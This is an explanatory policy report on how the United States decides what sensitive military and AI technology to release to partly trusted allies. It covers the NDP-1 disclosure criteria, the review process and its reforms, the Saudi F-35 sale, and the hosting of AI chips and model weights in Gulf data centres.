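# Protecting AI models and data centres hosted in partly trusted allied countries: what arms-export practice suggests

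## What does it mean to place sensitive technology with a partly trusted ally?

Arms exports place some of a country's most sensitive technology on another state's territory, and exports of artificial intelligence (AI) hardware have begun to do the same. The United States provides military equipment and services to more than 100 foreign governments and international organisations, according to *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In fiscal year 2024, it provided about $118 billion worth through its main government-to-government sales programme. In some buyer countries, a rival power has a foothold in ministries, armed forces or company networks. A partly trusted ally is a friendly state that receives sensitive technology even though the supplier knows or suspects that a rival's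 intelligence service has such access. The host country is the state where the weapon or data centre is located.

No government publishes a list of partly trusted allies, and a government can trust the same state more with one technology than with another. Charles Wald, a retired US Air Force general, said Washington had refused to sell the F-35 stealth fighter to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) for fear that the jet's technology would reach China. His remarks appear in *Ex-General Says Saudis Unlikely To Leak F-35 Tech*, an extract published by the think tank JINSA from a Fox News Digital article about a JINSA briefing. Yet in July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies, which gave Emirati firms access to the most advanced American AI chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) found no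 visible Emirati concession on relations with China in return.

### Three reasons for distrust

The simplest worry is that the recipient government will pass the technology on. In November 2025, as Saudi Arabia sought to buy F-35s, the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a letter on the proposed sale. They feared that Saudi Arabia might share the aircraft's technology, or what its pilots learned from flying it, with China, and noted that China had sold the Saudis ballistic missiles for decades. A leak of this kind would be deliberate, so the recipient government's promises matter, as does what it would lose by breaking them.

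Wald expected China to be the biggest issue in a Saudi sale, but "not because they would give it to the Chinese". He thought Chinese intelligence might get at the aircraft without Saudi help, though he was less worried about this than some. *US officials raise concerns over Saudi Arabia's bid for F-35 jets* (Ward, 2025) relayed a New York Times story about a Pentagon intelligence report, which warned that China could acquire the technology if the sale went ahead. A loyal government can keep all its promises and still lose the secret to a spy in its air force, so the supplier has to assess how good the recipient's own security is.

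All of this is a forecast. The public knows of the intelligence report only through unnamed people familiar with it, and Wald estimated that Saudi Arabia would wait about five years for its first aircraft even after approval. The Saudi case shows how American officials reason about the two dangers, but not how often either happens.

The remaining risk is that the territory itself may be attacked, however loyal its government. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data-centre facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged structures and cut power, and the sprinklers then caused water damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain sites again in July, Just Security reported. Both hosts had remained loyal to Washington, and those close ties may have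 made them targets. Iranian state media justified the Bahrain strike by the site's supposed support for American military and intelligence work. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE has since begun to redesign its largest AI project, a single campus of ten square miles outside Abu Dhabi, as a network of smaller and better protected sites, some perhaps underground. The article relies on a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

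An allied country can also change sides. Iran bought F-14 fighters from the United States under the Shah, and the government that took power in the 1979 revolution inherited them. A security agreement with the Shah's government would not have helped, because that government no longer existed.

### Selling and hosting

A sale gives the buyer ownership and physical control of the item. After a foreign air force buys a jet, it keeps the jet on its own base, and its own mechanics open the panels. The seller keeps some contractual rights and whatever leverage it can find. Under hosting, the item is abroad but its owner still owns and runs it, as when an American company operates its own servers in a foreign city.

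AI projects in the Gulf include both, sometimes within one agreement. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, compared who owns and who operates four of them. In the UAE, Microsoft runs its own cloud and AI software inside a data centre that belongs to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company under effective state control. In Saudi Arabia, the chip designer Nvidia agreed to supply processors to Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund and was to own and operate everything itself. Chavez called such arrangements "not functionally equivalent" because the further American firms are from daily operations, the harder it is to notice that something has gone wrong. Chavez wrote in October 2025, before the Commerce Department issued its main chip licences for the region and the July 2026 rule, so the terms of particular deals may have changed since.

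Under a preliminary 2025 agreement with the US, the UAE could reportedly receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About 100,000 would be sold to the Emirati firm G42 for its own systems, and about 400,000 would be hosted in the country by American firms.

When a company hosts its technology in an allied country, its control over that technology is uncertain because its staff there work under the host's laws. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) grant in *The Compute Coalition* that a host country does not automatically control the models that a foreign company trains or runs there. But the host can still require the company to take on local partners, keep data inside the country and submit to inspection, and a firm that has already spent billions on a site would find it hard to refuse. Brookings also points out that local law may compel a company to disclose data or change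 its operations, and that even close allies' legal and intelligence frameworks do not always match American interests.

### Chips, training, inference and weights

A modern AI model is essentially a very large collection of learned numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Weights are the largest part of a model's "parameters", according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide by a commission that advises Congress on China. To train a model, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights until it performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests.

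Both run on AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of the day, takes a huge number of chips.

Weights are data, so a thief can copy them without removing the originals, then run the model on other chips without paying for the training. Developers of closed models therefore keep the weights to themselves and give customers access only through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download.

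A rival can also learn from a closed model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

### Four ways for American AI to be present abroad

The most complete transfer is the sale of chips to a local firm. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the export of 35,000 Nvidia processors to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Just Security estimated that this was enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. The buyer decides what to run, subject to the licence, and the data centre need not hold any American model. The seller fears misuse of the computing power. The researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer, a publication about AI, that recipient countries could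 smuggle chips to China, sell China access to them over the internet, or train models themselves and send those models to China.

An American company may instead run a data centre abroad that serves a finished model to customers. Running inference near customers gives them faster responses, and many countries have privacy or data laws that require some of the work to happen at home. In September 2024 the US government approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE, with limits on who could use them. The machines must hold a working copy of the model to answer requests, so such a data centre brings the weights of any closed model it serves into the host country.

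Training models abroad puts more at risk. Brookings regards sites that develop frontier models, including those that run inference for research, as particularly exposed because so much value is concentrated in one building. Yusuf Mahmood, a research fellow at the policy institute RAND, told Transformer that he expects weights to be "significantly harder to adequately secure" if companies build abroad. Companies also have less reason to train models abroad than to serve customers from there, since no customer is waiting for a reply during training. They consider it because some countries offer electricity, capital and speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that before the war with Iran, a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Even so, about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing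 clusters were on American soil in 2025.

The lightest form is remote access alone, in which the chips and weights stay in the United States and the foreign customer sends requests through an API. Little can leak except what the model's answers reveal, though distillation shows that this may be a lot. The supplier can also cut off access at will. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, and Anthropic found it simplest to cut off all its customers, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, called the extension of export controls to models and to access to them unprecedented. The department rescinded the order after Anthropic added safeguards, according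 to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, but allied users had by then learned that they could lose a frontier model overnight.

Remote access can also work the other way, by giving a rival the use of the chips. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reported that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was suspected of selling Chinese companies remote use of American chips. This would not have required smuggling, because the chips could stay in the data centre while customers in China used their computing power. New American rules in November 2026 targeted this practice by requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's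 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Who decides, and how much the public can see

The US defence department owns most of the military technology at issue and reviews whether a foreign government may have it. The State Department supervises arms exports as part of foreign policy and sits on the committee that rules on exceptions to the policy for sharing military secrets. The Commerce Department controls goods with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces the rules. It sorts countries into groups that face stricter or looser controls. Other offices also intervene. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule that the bureau issued.

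The United States is the main case because American companies design the leading chips and build many of the leading models, so its government is involved in most decisions about placing frontier AI abroad. It also publishes more than most arms-exporting governments about how it makes such decisions, in regulations, audits and letters from Congress.

Much of the relevant information is still unavailable. The defence department's 2024 review of its release process is not public, and officials told GAO that some staff who handle foreign requests lack the clearance to see the policy databases or learn why colleagues refused a request. AI agreements can be just as closed. The assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 is the most developed arrangement Chavez examined, but its text has not been published.

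This limits what anyone outside government can conclude. Officials told GAO that the release process generally works well, but the audit covered procedure, staffing and reform, and did not test whether recipients had kept the secrets they received. Evidence on that point comes mostly from inspections that found fault and from losses that became public. This evidence is lopsided because protections that worked and thefts that nobody noticed leave no public trace.

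## How does the United States decide what a foreign government may receive?

A sale of sensitive American weapons usually begins with a request from the buyer, made either in a formal letter or in conversation with the American military staff at the US embassy. The Pentagon then decides whether the buyer may have the equipment, which it calls technology release. It also decides whether the buyer may have the secret information that goes with the equipment, such as classified briefings, which it calls foreign disclosure. Even if the Pentagon approves both, only the State and Commerce Departments can authorise the export, according to *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security* from the Defense Security Cooperation University (DSCU), which trains the officials who handle arms transfers.

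### The search for a precedent

The army, navy and air force handle most requests, because one of them usually owns the technology the buyer wants. That service appoints a specialist, often a foreign disclosure officer, who checks that the request is detailed enough and asks the buyer for more detail if it is not. The specialist then looks for a policy that already allows this country to have the technology, or for a case in which the United States shared something similar with it. According to GAO, the search can take from a few days to a year. Officials estimated that fewer than one request in ten is delayed at this stage, usually because the technology is new.

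If the officer finds a policy or precedent and the request stays within the limits for that country, the officer can approve it under authority delegated by the service. The file then goes to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which runs government-to-government sales, for final approval. Officials estimate that about 7,000 cases a year go through release review, and most are decided this way. One official estimated that over 70 percent of cases continue an existing sale, for instance by updating equipment that the country already has. GAO did not independently validate these estimates.

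This reliance on precedent saves a lot of work, but it gives the first sale to a country unusual weight because later requests start from what that sale allowed. A precedent can also outlast the conditions that justified it. The main safeguard is a review after a known loss, so a theft that nobody has noticed does not trigger it. If a foreign government compromises American secrets, the part of the Pentagon that produced them must assess the damage, and the chair of the National Disclosure Policy Committee considers whether the policy should change.

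### What happens without a precedent

If the officer finds nothing that covers the request, the service can refuse it or, if it has the authority, write a new policy. Otherwise the request goes to specialised reviewers, each responsible for one kind of technology. Some cover stealth, which makes aircraft and ships hard to detect, and the means of defeating it. Others cover secure communications equipment, night vision, satellite positioning (GPS) or technology that falls under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal understanding among states that try to limit the spread of missiles. DSCU counts thirteen such review processes, known in the Pentagon as "pipes", although the department has merged some of the committees behind them.

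One weapon can need several reviews. GAO's example is a stealthy fighter with night vision and GPS, which might go before three groups. If the sale also requires an exception to the rules on military secrets, the National Disclosure Policy Committee has to consider it too. If any of these reviewers objects, the Pentagon denies the request.

When reviewers object to a sale, officials often try to find out why and then change either the request or the equipment. Suppose the stealth reviewers and the disclosure committee accept the sale of an aircraft, but the communications reviewers object to its radio. Officials may look for another radio that the communications reviewers will accept and sell the aircraft with that one instead. The veto therefore affects what an ally receives as well as whether it receives anything. This matters most for a partly trusted ally, because officials can remove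 the component they worry about without refusing the whole sale.

The buyer may learn little about any of this, because a disclosure officer who lacks the clearance to follow discussions of engineering changes cannot explain the delay.

### The five criteria

For classified military information, officials apply National Disclosure Policy-1 (NDP-1), which DSCA describes as national policy for all US departments that release such information. NDP-1 is itself classified, but its criteria are not. They appear in a directive that puts the policy into effect inside the Pentagon, the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992). A disclosure must meet all five:

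1. It is consistent with American foreign policy and national security objectives concerning the recipient.
2. It is consistent with American military and security objectives.
3. The recipient will protect the information to substantially the same degree as the United States does.
4. The benefit to the United States is at least equal to the value of the information.
5. The disclosure contains only what its purpose requires.

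GAO's description of the directive refers to a 2009 executive order, so a later edition may exist and details of the 1992 wording may have changed. But DSCU still teaches the criteria in much the same form.

A close ally that shares Washington's aims can still fail this test if its ministries leak secrets. So can one that guards secrets well but does not need the ones it wants. Without an exception, a strong case on one criterion does not make up for failing another.

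The criterion on military objectives matters most for partly trusted allies. The directive gives the example that the loss of advanced technology must not create an unreasonable risk to the American military position, "regardless of the intended recipient". In DSCU's version, this is the whole criterion. Officials therefore have to consider what a rival could do with the technology if it escaped, and a weapon whose secrets would ruin an American advantage fails the criterion even when the buyer is loyal.

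Under the protection criterion, officials assess whether the buyer is willing and able to protect what it receives. They look for a security agreement as evidence of intent, and rely on inspections and intelligence assessments to judge ability.

The benefit criterion is the loosest of the five, because the value of a secret and the value of a stronger ally can't be measured in the same unit. The directive lists examples of possible benefits: information the other country supplies in return, a joint project with a military or technical advantage, or a stronger military in a country whose strength helps the United States. Officials have to use judgement to weigh these, which leaves room for political pressure for or against sharing.

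### What the recipient must promise

A favourable decision is still not enough for the transfer to begin. The recipient government must first agree to eight conditions:

- It will not reveal the information, or the fact that it has it, to a third country without written American permission.
- It will protect the information to substantially the same degree as the United States does.
- It will use the information only for the agreed military or other purposes.
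- It will report any known or suspected compromise promptly and fully.
- It will give access only to people and facilities with the right security clearance and an official need to know.
- The information will travel through government-to-government channels.
- Security experts from each country may visit the other to review how it protects secrets.
- The recipient will meet any special terms that the United States sets.

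A general security agreement, in which two governments promise to protect each other's secrets, normally covers these points. The United States has made such agreements with about 72 countries, according to DSCU. Without one, officials can write the conditions into the sales contract or a separate agreement for the weapon programme. American law also requires recipients to make promises about how they will transfer, use and protect controlled military equipment in general, and every government-to-government sales offer includes these promises as standard terms.

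Several conditions depend on the recipient's institutions. The recipient's government issues the clearances, so a spy who has passed its vetting meets the condition on access. A government can report only a compromise that it knows about or suspects. The right to visit applies only "when mutually convenient", which gives the host some control over timing.

### Eight kinds of secret

The Department of Defense directive divides classified military information into eight categories, so that officials can share one kind with a country and withhold another.

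| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1. Organisation, training and employment of forces | General tactics and doctrine |
| 2. Military materiel and munitions | Equipment in production or service, and how to operate and maintain it |
| 3. Applied research and development | Engineering data and designs for equipment still in development |
| 4. Production information | Designs, specifications and manufacturing techniques |
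| 5. Combined operations, planning and readiness | What allies need for joint exercises and operations |
| 6. US order of battle | American forces in a particular area |
| 7. North American defence | Plans, operations and equipment for defending the continent |
| 8. Military intelligence | Military information about foreign countries |

A classified annex to NDP-1 sets the highest level of classified information that each country may receive in each category. A country might be eligible for secret information on operating a missile but nothing on making one. Under the 1992 rules, the annex's charts are secret, and so is any comparison of two countries' limits. An ally therefore cannot look up how its limits compare with its neighbours', and outsiders cannot use the annex to judge how far the United States trusts a particular government.

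Officials treat production information more strictly than operating information mainly because of the fifth criterion. An air force that buys a fighter needs to know how to fly it, repair it and train its pilots, but not how to build it. The directive therefore requires officials to withhold production know-how and research data when the purpose is a sale of equipment. A country that has permission to manufacture an item under an agreement with the United States may receive the data for that item only. Even maintenance data must match the level of repair that officials have approved for the country.

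The possible damage also depends on what kind of information is stolen. A stolen operating manual may show a rival what a weapon can do and perhaps how to counter it. Stolen manufacturing techniques may help the rival build the weapon or improve its own, and they remain useful after the weapon has left service. The recipient's engineers could also use these techniques in their own arms industry. Withholding the techniques limits what spies in the recipient country can find.

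The United States also controls when it releases information. Before a sale is complete, officials should disclose only general information about the weapon, usually classified no higher than confidential, the lowest of the three American classification levels. They withhold its specific weaknesses and its defences against countermeasures until the buyer has committed to the purchase, which limits what a prospective customer learns if it withdraws.

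Officials must also avoid giving a false impression that classified information is available. They need permission before they make any proposal that could lead to its disclosure. Much military hardware is unclassified while the information needed to use it is classified, so the permission must cover the highest classification level that the whole sale would eventually require. Until officials have that permission, they may not release even price data or unclassified details specific to the weapon, according to DSCU. Some buyers' laws forbid a formal request to the United States until the buyer has held a competition among several suppliers. In those cases, embassy staff can ask the Pentagon to start its review early, based on a probable request.

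### Exceptions

Officials can seek an exception when a disclosure fails a criterion or a condition, exceeds the country's classification limit or conflicts with a specific policy on that country or weapon. The National Disclosure Policy Committee normally decides whether to grant it. The State Department, the three military departments, the Secretary of Defense's office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff vote on every case, and other members, such as the intelligence community and the Energy Department, may vote on matters that concern them directly. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense can also grant exceptions on their own. The top two officials at the State Department may also authorise such a disclosure, but only with the consent of the department or agency responsible for the information.

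The requirements for requesting an exception show what officials are supposed to consider. For equipment or technology, the Department of Defense directive calls for an analysis of how easily someone could reverse-engineer the item, whether the recipient has the skill to do so, whether similar technology is available elsewhere, and which other governments already have it. Applicants must also gather the views of the US embassy and the regional American commander. If the committee has not inspected the country's security, applicants must try to obtain an intelligence assessment. They cannot simply state that the country has received secrets before and that nothing suggests a loss.

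An exception may cover a single event, such as a briefing, or a long programme. Officials review exceptions for long programmes every year. The committee should have ten full working days to consider each request. A disclosure officer must refuse or refer anything outside the policy, but senior officials can decide that the benefit justifies an exception.

Another exception applies when fighting is under way or imminent. A senior American commander may then share classified information up to top secret with an allied force that is actively taking part, if the combined operation requires it. The commander reports the disclosure to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who notifies the disclosure committee's chair. The committee's chair can then limit any further sharing. Review normally comes before disclosure, but here it comes afterwards, despite some risk to secrets, because an ally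 in combat may need a warning or a target location at once.

### Ukraine and the cost of speed

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, by contrast, Ukraine's requests went through the release process because American forces were not fighting beside its army. Reviewers had few precedents to rely on, since the two countries had no existing defence trade relationship, but the administration gave the requests priority. One official told GAO that some reviews that would typically have taken a year took weeks, and the Pentagon's 2024 review of the process recorded some that took only hours.

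The Pentagon achieved this speed through overtime and by moving other countries' requests down the queue. The episode suggests that much of the usual delay is waiting time, which higher priority and more staff can shorten. It does not show that every review could safely be done in weeks, and GAO did not examine whether reviewers missed anything because they were hurrying.

Staff are scarce in normal times too. Six of the ten organisations the Pentagon surveyed for its 2024 review had missed deadlines, and they blamed some of the delays on a lack of staff. The Navy estimated that it was 126 full-time employees short, while its caseload had grown. Some disclosure officers in the field change posts after six months to three years, often just as they have become good at the work. Money is also a problem. Buyers pay an administrative surcharge on each government-to-government sale, but under a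 2024 DSCA memorandum the Pentagon cannot spend it on deciding whether to release the technology.

### Who owns the process?

Critics also point out that nobody is in charge of the process. The disclosure committee cannot tell the navy or the stealth reviewers what to decide, nor can they direct the committee. Officials described the arrangement to GAO as "hydra-headed", and a 2024 RAND study for DSCA found that no organisation had absolute authority over a case. The services keep separate databases, so an army officer who handles a weapon with navy components may have to ask a navy colleague which rules apply. Only some reviewers work to a deadline. The National Security Agency, which leads the review of communications equipment, aims for ten days but has no fixed limit.

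Arms companies and foreign buyers share this criticism. Breaking Defense mentioned their complaints about slowness when President Trump signed Executive Order 14268, *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability*, in April 2025. The order calls for a "rapid and transparent" sales system that would strengthen both allies and American industry, and it directs the Pentagon and the State Department to plan how to consolidate release approvals. Officials told GAO that the order gave the Pentagon new authority to compel the various reviewers to carry out certain reforms.

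State Department officials, by contrast, told GAO that the process has to be deliberative because many offices have a legitimate interest and the technology is increasingly sophisticated. They said speeding it up could be dangerous because it is difficult to do without sacrificing the integrity of the process. Pentagon officials also estimated that only a small percentage of cases get stuck, but those can be the ones that matter most. GAO's example of a case in which reviewers may fail to agree is a high-risk partner's request for an advanced fighter, where a delay may reflect a real disagreement about risk.

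The two sides are partly talking about different cases. A long review adds little when an ally requests spare parts for aircraft it has flown for twenty years. The Pentagon can speed up such requests with "anticipatory" policies, which specify in advance how reviewers will treat a technology for a group of countries. Since 2017 it has also let more offices decide cases involving key allies or technologies without the disclosure committee, which officials say saves about ten business days per case. Neither measure helps much when the technology is new and the partner's security is in doubt, because in those cases reviewers spend the time making a judgement.

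### The reforms since 2025

The Pentagon began carrying out its reform plan in November 2025, with 33 actions to complete within a year. By May 2026 officials had completed 26, and they told GAO they were on track to finish the other seven by November 2026. If they did, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced it. Although most of the actions were complete by May, officials reported that only one of the six groups of reforms GAO listed from the 2024 review was complete, the lessons from Ukraine. Work on staffing, a shared record of decisions and common measures of performance was continuing.

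The Pentagon has also changed who supervises the process. In November 2025 the Department of War, as the defence department is now called, issued the memorandum *Unifying the Department's Arms Transfer and Security Cooperation Enterprise* (2025). It ordered the transfer of DSCA and the Defense Technology Security Administration, which leads the release reforms, from the department's policy chief to its acquisition chief. Saliman's *DoW Finalizes Arms Transfer Realignment* (2026) reported that the new structure was operating by February 2026.

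The memorandum presents the move as creating a clear line of authority over more than 16,000 open government-to-government cases, worth $903 billion. Bringing technology security closer to weapon design may also help, because engineers can plan for foreign buyers early. But the official who now supervises the technology-security agency is also responsible for delivering weapons, and one stated aim of the change is to "strategically increase total defense sales". The policy chief keeps responsibility for strategic direction, but whether that is enough to protect an unwelcome refusal will depend on how the two offices work together.

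The Pentagon has tried to centralise release decisions before. Under *DTM-11-053* (2012), it set up a central office to process major decisions for a senior steering group. Officials later told GAO that the group had not dealt effectively with stuck cases. The current reforms include a new group, and the earlier attempt is a reason for caution about it, because an office that collects files does not necessarily have the power to settle disputes between reviewers.

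Other parts of the government are pushing in the same direction. An executive order (Federal Register, 2026) gives priority in arms sales to partners that have invested in their own defence, matter to American military plans or contribute to American economic security. In November 2026 the State Department announced plans to decide export licences within 50 days where practicable, down from 60. It also plans to approve some transfers to its most trusted partners in advance (IANS, *US plans faster arms-export approvals, new license route for trusted partners*, 2026). The licensing changes leave the Pentagon's release reviews in place.

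Congress has asked for changes to the disclosure policy. Section 1086 of the annual defence act, reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI law as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1086* (2025), required the Pentagon to produce a reform framework within 180 days of December 2025. The framework must recommend updates to NDP-1 to accommodate artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and other new fields. The section concerns military technology and does not bring commercial AI models under NDP-1, but it shows that Congress considers the existing policy out of date for AI.

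The same law requires measures of how well the policies enable transfers while protecting American technology. The Pentagon's new measures, as GAO described them, mostly count requests and track how long reviews take. They will show whether the process has become faster, but not whether recipients keep the secrets they are given. The law also requires a yearly audit of licence applications denied because of the Pentagon's technology policies, but no matching audit of approvals.

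## What happens when the recipient is known to be spied on?

None of NDP-1's five criteria for sharing military secrets mentions foreign spies. When American officials learn that a rival has agents or equipment inside a buyer's armed forces, they have to work out how likely the buyer is to lose the secret and how much harm the loss would do, which are separate tests under NDP-1.

### Intent and capability

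The protection criterion combines judgements of whether the recipient government intends to guard a secret and whether it can. A general security agreement is partial evidence of intent. The 1992 Department of Defense directive lists four usual sources for judging capability: security assessments by the US embassy, risk assessments by the CIA, the disclosure committee's security surveys and the country's past record.

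An ally with spies in its ranks may easily show that it intends to keep a secret. Its ministers want to keep it and have promised in writing to do so, and the agreement stays in force even if many of their officers work for someone else. Doubts about such an ally are therefore mostly about its ability to keep the secret, which is harder to judge from outside.

For a security survey, the committee sends a team of American specialists to check how the other government handles classified material. The Pentagon publishes a yearly schedule of surveys, and the military services lend the staff and pay their travel costs. The team is briefed before leaving and writes its report together. In the 1970s a survey had to come before any new programme of classified disclosures, according to the CIA's *Agency Participation in National Military Information Disclosure Policy Committee (NDPC)* (1975), an internal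 memorandum released in 2002. By 1992 a survey was only one of several sources that officials could use.

A visiting team can check vetting rules, storage and record-keeping. It is much less likely to identify a cleared officer who reports to a foreign service, and the committee depends on intelligence agencies for that. In 1969 the State Department drafted a policy that would have removed the CIA's director from the committee to reduce bureaucracy. The director objected that he usually had the best information on security in foreign countries, and that it might not reach the other members any other way. He settled for the limited vote that the intelligence community still has.

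### Assuming that the secret gets out

Officials applying the test of unreasonable risk instead assume that the technology has already reached a rival, so the recipient's loyalty and how securely it stores the technology do not affect the result.

Under NDP-1, officials have to be satisfied separately about the chance of losing a secret and the harm its loss would do. On paper, a secret whose loss would be disastrous cannot be shared even with a very careful buyer, and even a minor secret cannot be shared with a careless one. In practice, both tests leave room for judgement. The directive does not define "unreasonable", and the same criterion also calls for a "proper balance" between defence and foreign policy aims and the protection of secrets.

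Israel has flown the F-35 for a decade, and Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, expects more than 600 to be stationed at NATO air bases in Europe by the 2030s. Taken literally, the test would have required an exception for every one of those sales if losing the jet's technology were an unreasonable risk regardless of who held it. If officials judged the risk reasonable, it should be just as reasonable for Saudi Arabia, and the dispute comes down to how well the Saudis can protect the aircraft. Nothing public shows whether officials made exceptions or judged the risk reasonable.

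Congress receives a short, standard version of both judgements. The law requires the administration to notify it of large arms sales, and each notice has an unclassified annex on sensitive technology. The Congressional Record's *Arms Sales Notification* (2020) reproduces the notice for a proposed sale of F-35s to the UAE. The Pentagon warned in the notice that an advanced adversary who learned the system's details could develop countermeasures or build a similar one. The next paragraph recorded a determination that the UAE could protect the technology to substantially the same degree as the United States.

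The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Arms Sales Notification* (2026) has almost the same two paragraphs for 1,000 air-to-air missiles for Saudi Arabia, with the country's name changed. That notice went to Congress in May 2025, six months before the press reported an intelligence warning about Saudi Arabia and the F-35. The two positions may be compatible, because a country can be fit to guard a missile but not a stealth fighter. However, the standard wording doesn't show outsiders what evidence officials had or how they dealt with doubts. Senators can see more when a notice has a classified annex.

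### When a secret is lost

A damage review can begin without a report from the recipient. If an American military organisation learns of a compromise another way, it must promptly tell the part of the Pentagon that produced the information, which then assesses the damage. If nobody can establish where the information came from, the disclosure committee's chair assesses the damage instead.

The damage assessment covers much the same ground as the test of unreasonable risk, but it takes place after a leak and concerns a particular thief. It may start late, because a government that reports a leak may put its next purchase at risk and so has a reason to wait until it is sure. In the 1970s the committee's annual report to the National Security Council had to describe any compromises and what officials had done about them. It also had to explain any disclosure to a recipient not known to be able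 to protect the information. Those reports would be the best evidence on how often spied-on allies lose American secrets.

### The warning about Saudi Arabia

In the Saudi case, the warnings concern what China might obtain if the kingdom receives the F-35, and everything known about them comes from leaks to the New York Times. Nobody has publicly alleged that an American secret has already leaked.

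The first warning, which Ward relayed on 13 November 2025, came from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Four days later President Trump told reporters that he planned to sell the aircraft. "They've been a great ally," he said of the Saudis, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says U.S. Will Sell F-35s To Saudi Arabia*.

In June 2026 the State Department sent the sale to two congressional committees for informal approval. On 16 September the New York Times described a more recent DIA report. According to Ynet's *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal* (2026), which recounts the newspaper's story, the analysts examined the Chinese military's access to Saudi bases and the kingdom's use of Chinese telecommunications equipment. They questioned whether American and Saudi officials could secure the sites that would house sensitive F-35 systems.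 Pentagon officials worried most about the jet's radar and surveillance technology. i24NEWS's *US Intel Raises China Espionage Concerns Over Saudi F-35 Deal* (2026) adds that the doubts extended to the aircraft's computer systems and maintenance equipment. Both outlets relied on the New York Times story, so neither independently confirms it.

An air force that buys the F-35 also buys a logistics system that manages the jet's spare parts, repairs and training. A data network connects that system with the aircraft, their users and government computers, so maintenance data travels through infrastructure in the host country. In their letter of November 2025, the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP pointed out that the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei had opened a cloud facility in Riyadh in 2023 that supports government services. China Telecom, a Chinese network operator,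 followed in 2024 with a project to supply Saudi government institutions with 5G, cloud computing and AI services. The Democrats feared that Beijing could use its control over these companies to reach F-35 data.

Chinese equipment would not necessarily carry any F-35 data, because a country can use Huawei for its civil networks and keep it away from its air bases. The Democrats asked the administration how much the Saudi defence ministry itself relies on Chinese services, and no answer appears to be public.

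The Jerusalem Post's *US officials warn China could acquire F-35 tech through Saudi Arabia* reported that the analysts in the September report also thought only American and Saudi personnel should enter sites storing F-35 technology. They doubted that Riyadh would agree to limit its contact with the Chinese military and remove Chinese equipment from its networks. According to Ynet, the equipment came from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, and the concern covered communications infrastructure and defence installations connected with the F-35.

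Most of these doubts are about Saudi Arabia's intent. It could presumably keep Chinese officers out of a hangar, and it could replace network equipment at some cost, but the analysts were unsure whether it would accept such limits on its relationship with China, which it values. On the security of the sites, they doubted the ability of American officials as well as Saudi ones.

On 17 September, a day after the New York Times story, the State Department approved the sale. It covers 48 aircraft and 49 engines at an estimated $24.3 billion, according to Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). The State Department, the Pentagon and the Saudi embassy had declined to comment to the newspaper on the intelligence concerns. The Reuters report mentions no conditions on Chinese personnel or equipment, although the sales contract could contain some that never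 become public.

The sale still needed formal notification to Congress and a 30-day review, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump administration approves $24B sale of F-35 jets to Saudi Arabia* (2026). Congress can try to stop a sale with a joint resolution of disapproval, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Neither government appears to have announced a signed contract by early December 2026. So far the administration has gone ahead despite the warnings, and the public does not know what safeguards it has demanded.

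### The argument for selling anyway

The State Department's public justification is that the jets would help Saudi Arabia deter threats and operate better with American, regional and NATO forces. The war with Iran has made these needs more urgent. The kingdom's forces have struggled to defend against Iranian attacks, Ynet reported, and fighting with the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen, has resumed. Having an ally that cannot defend itself also harms the United States, in ways that a counterintelligence assessment would not normally consider.

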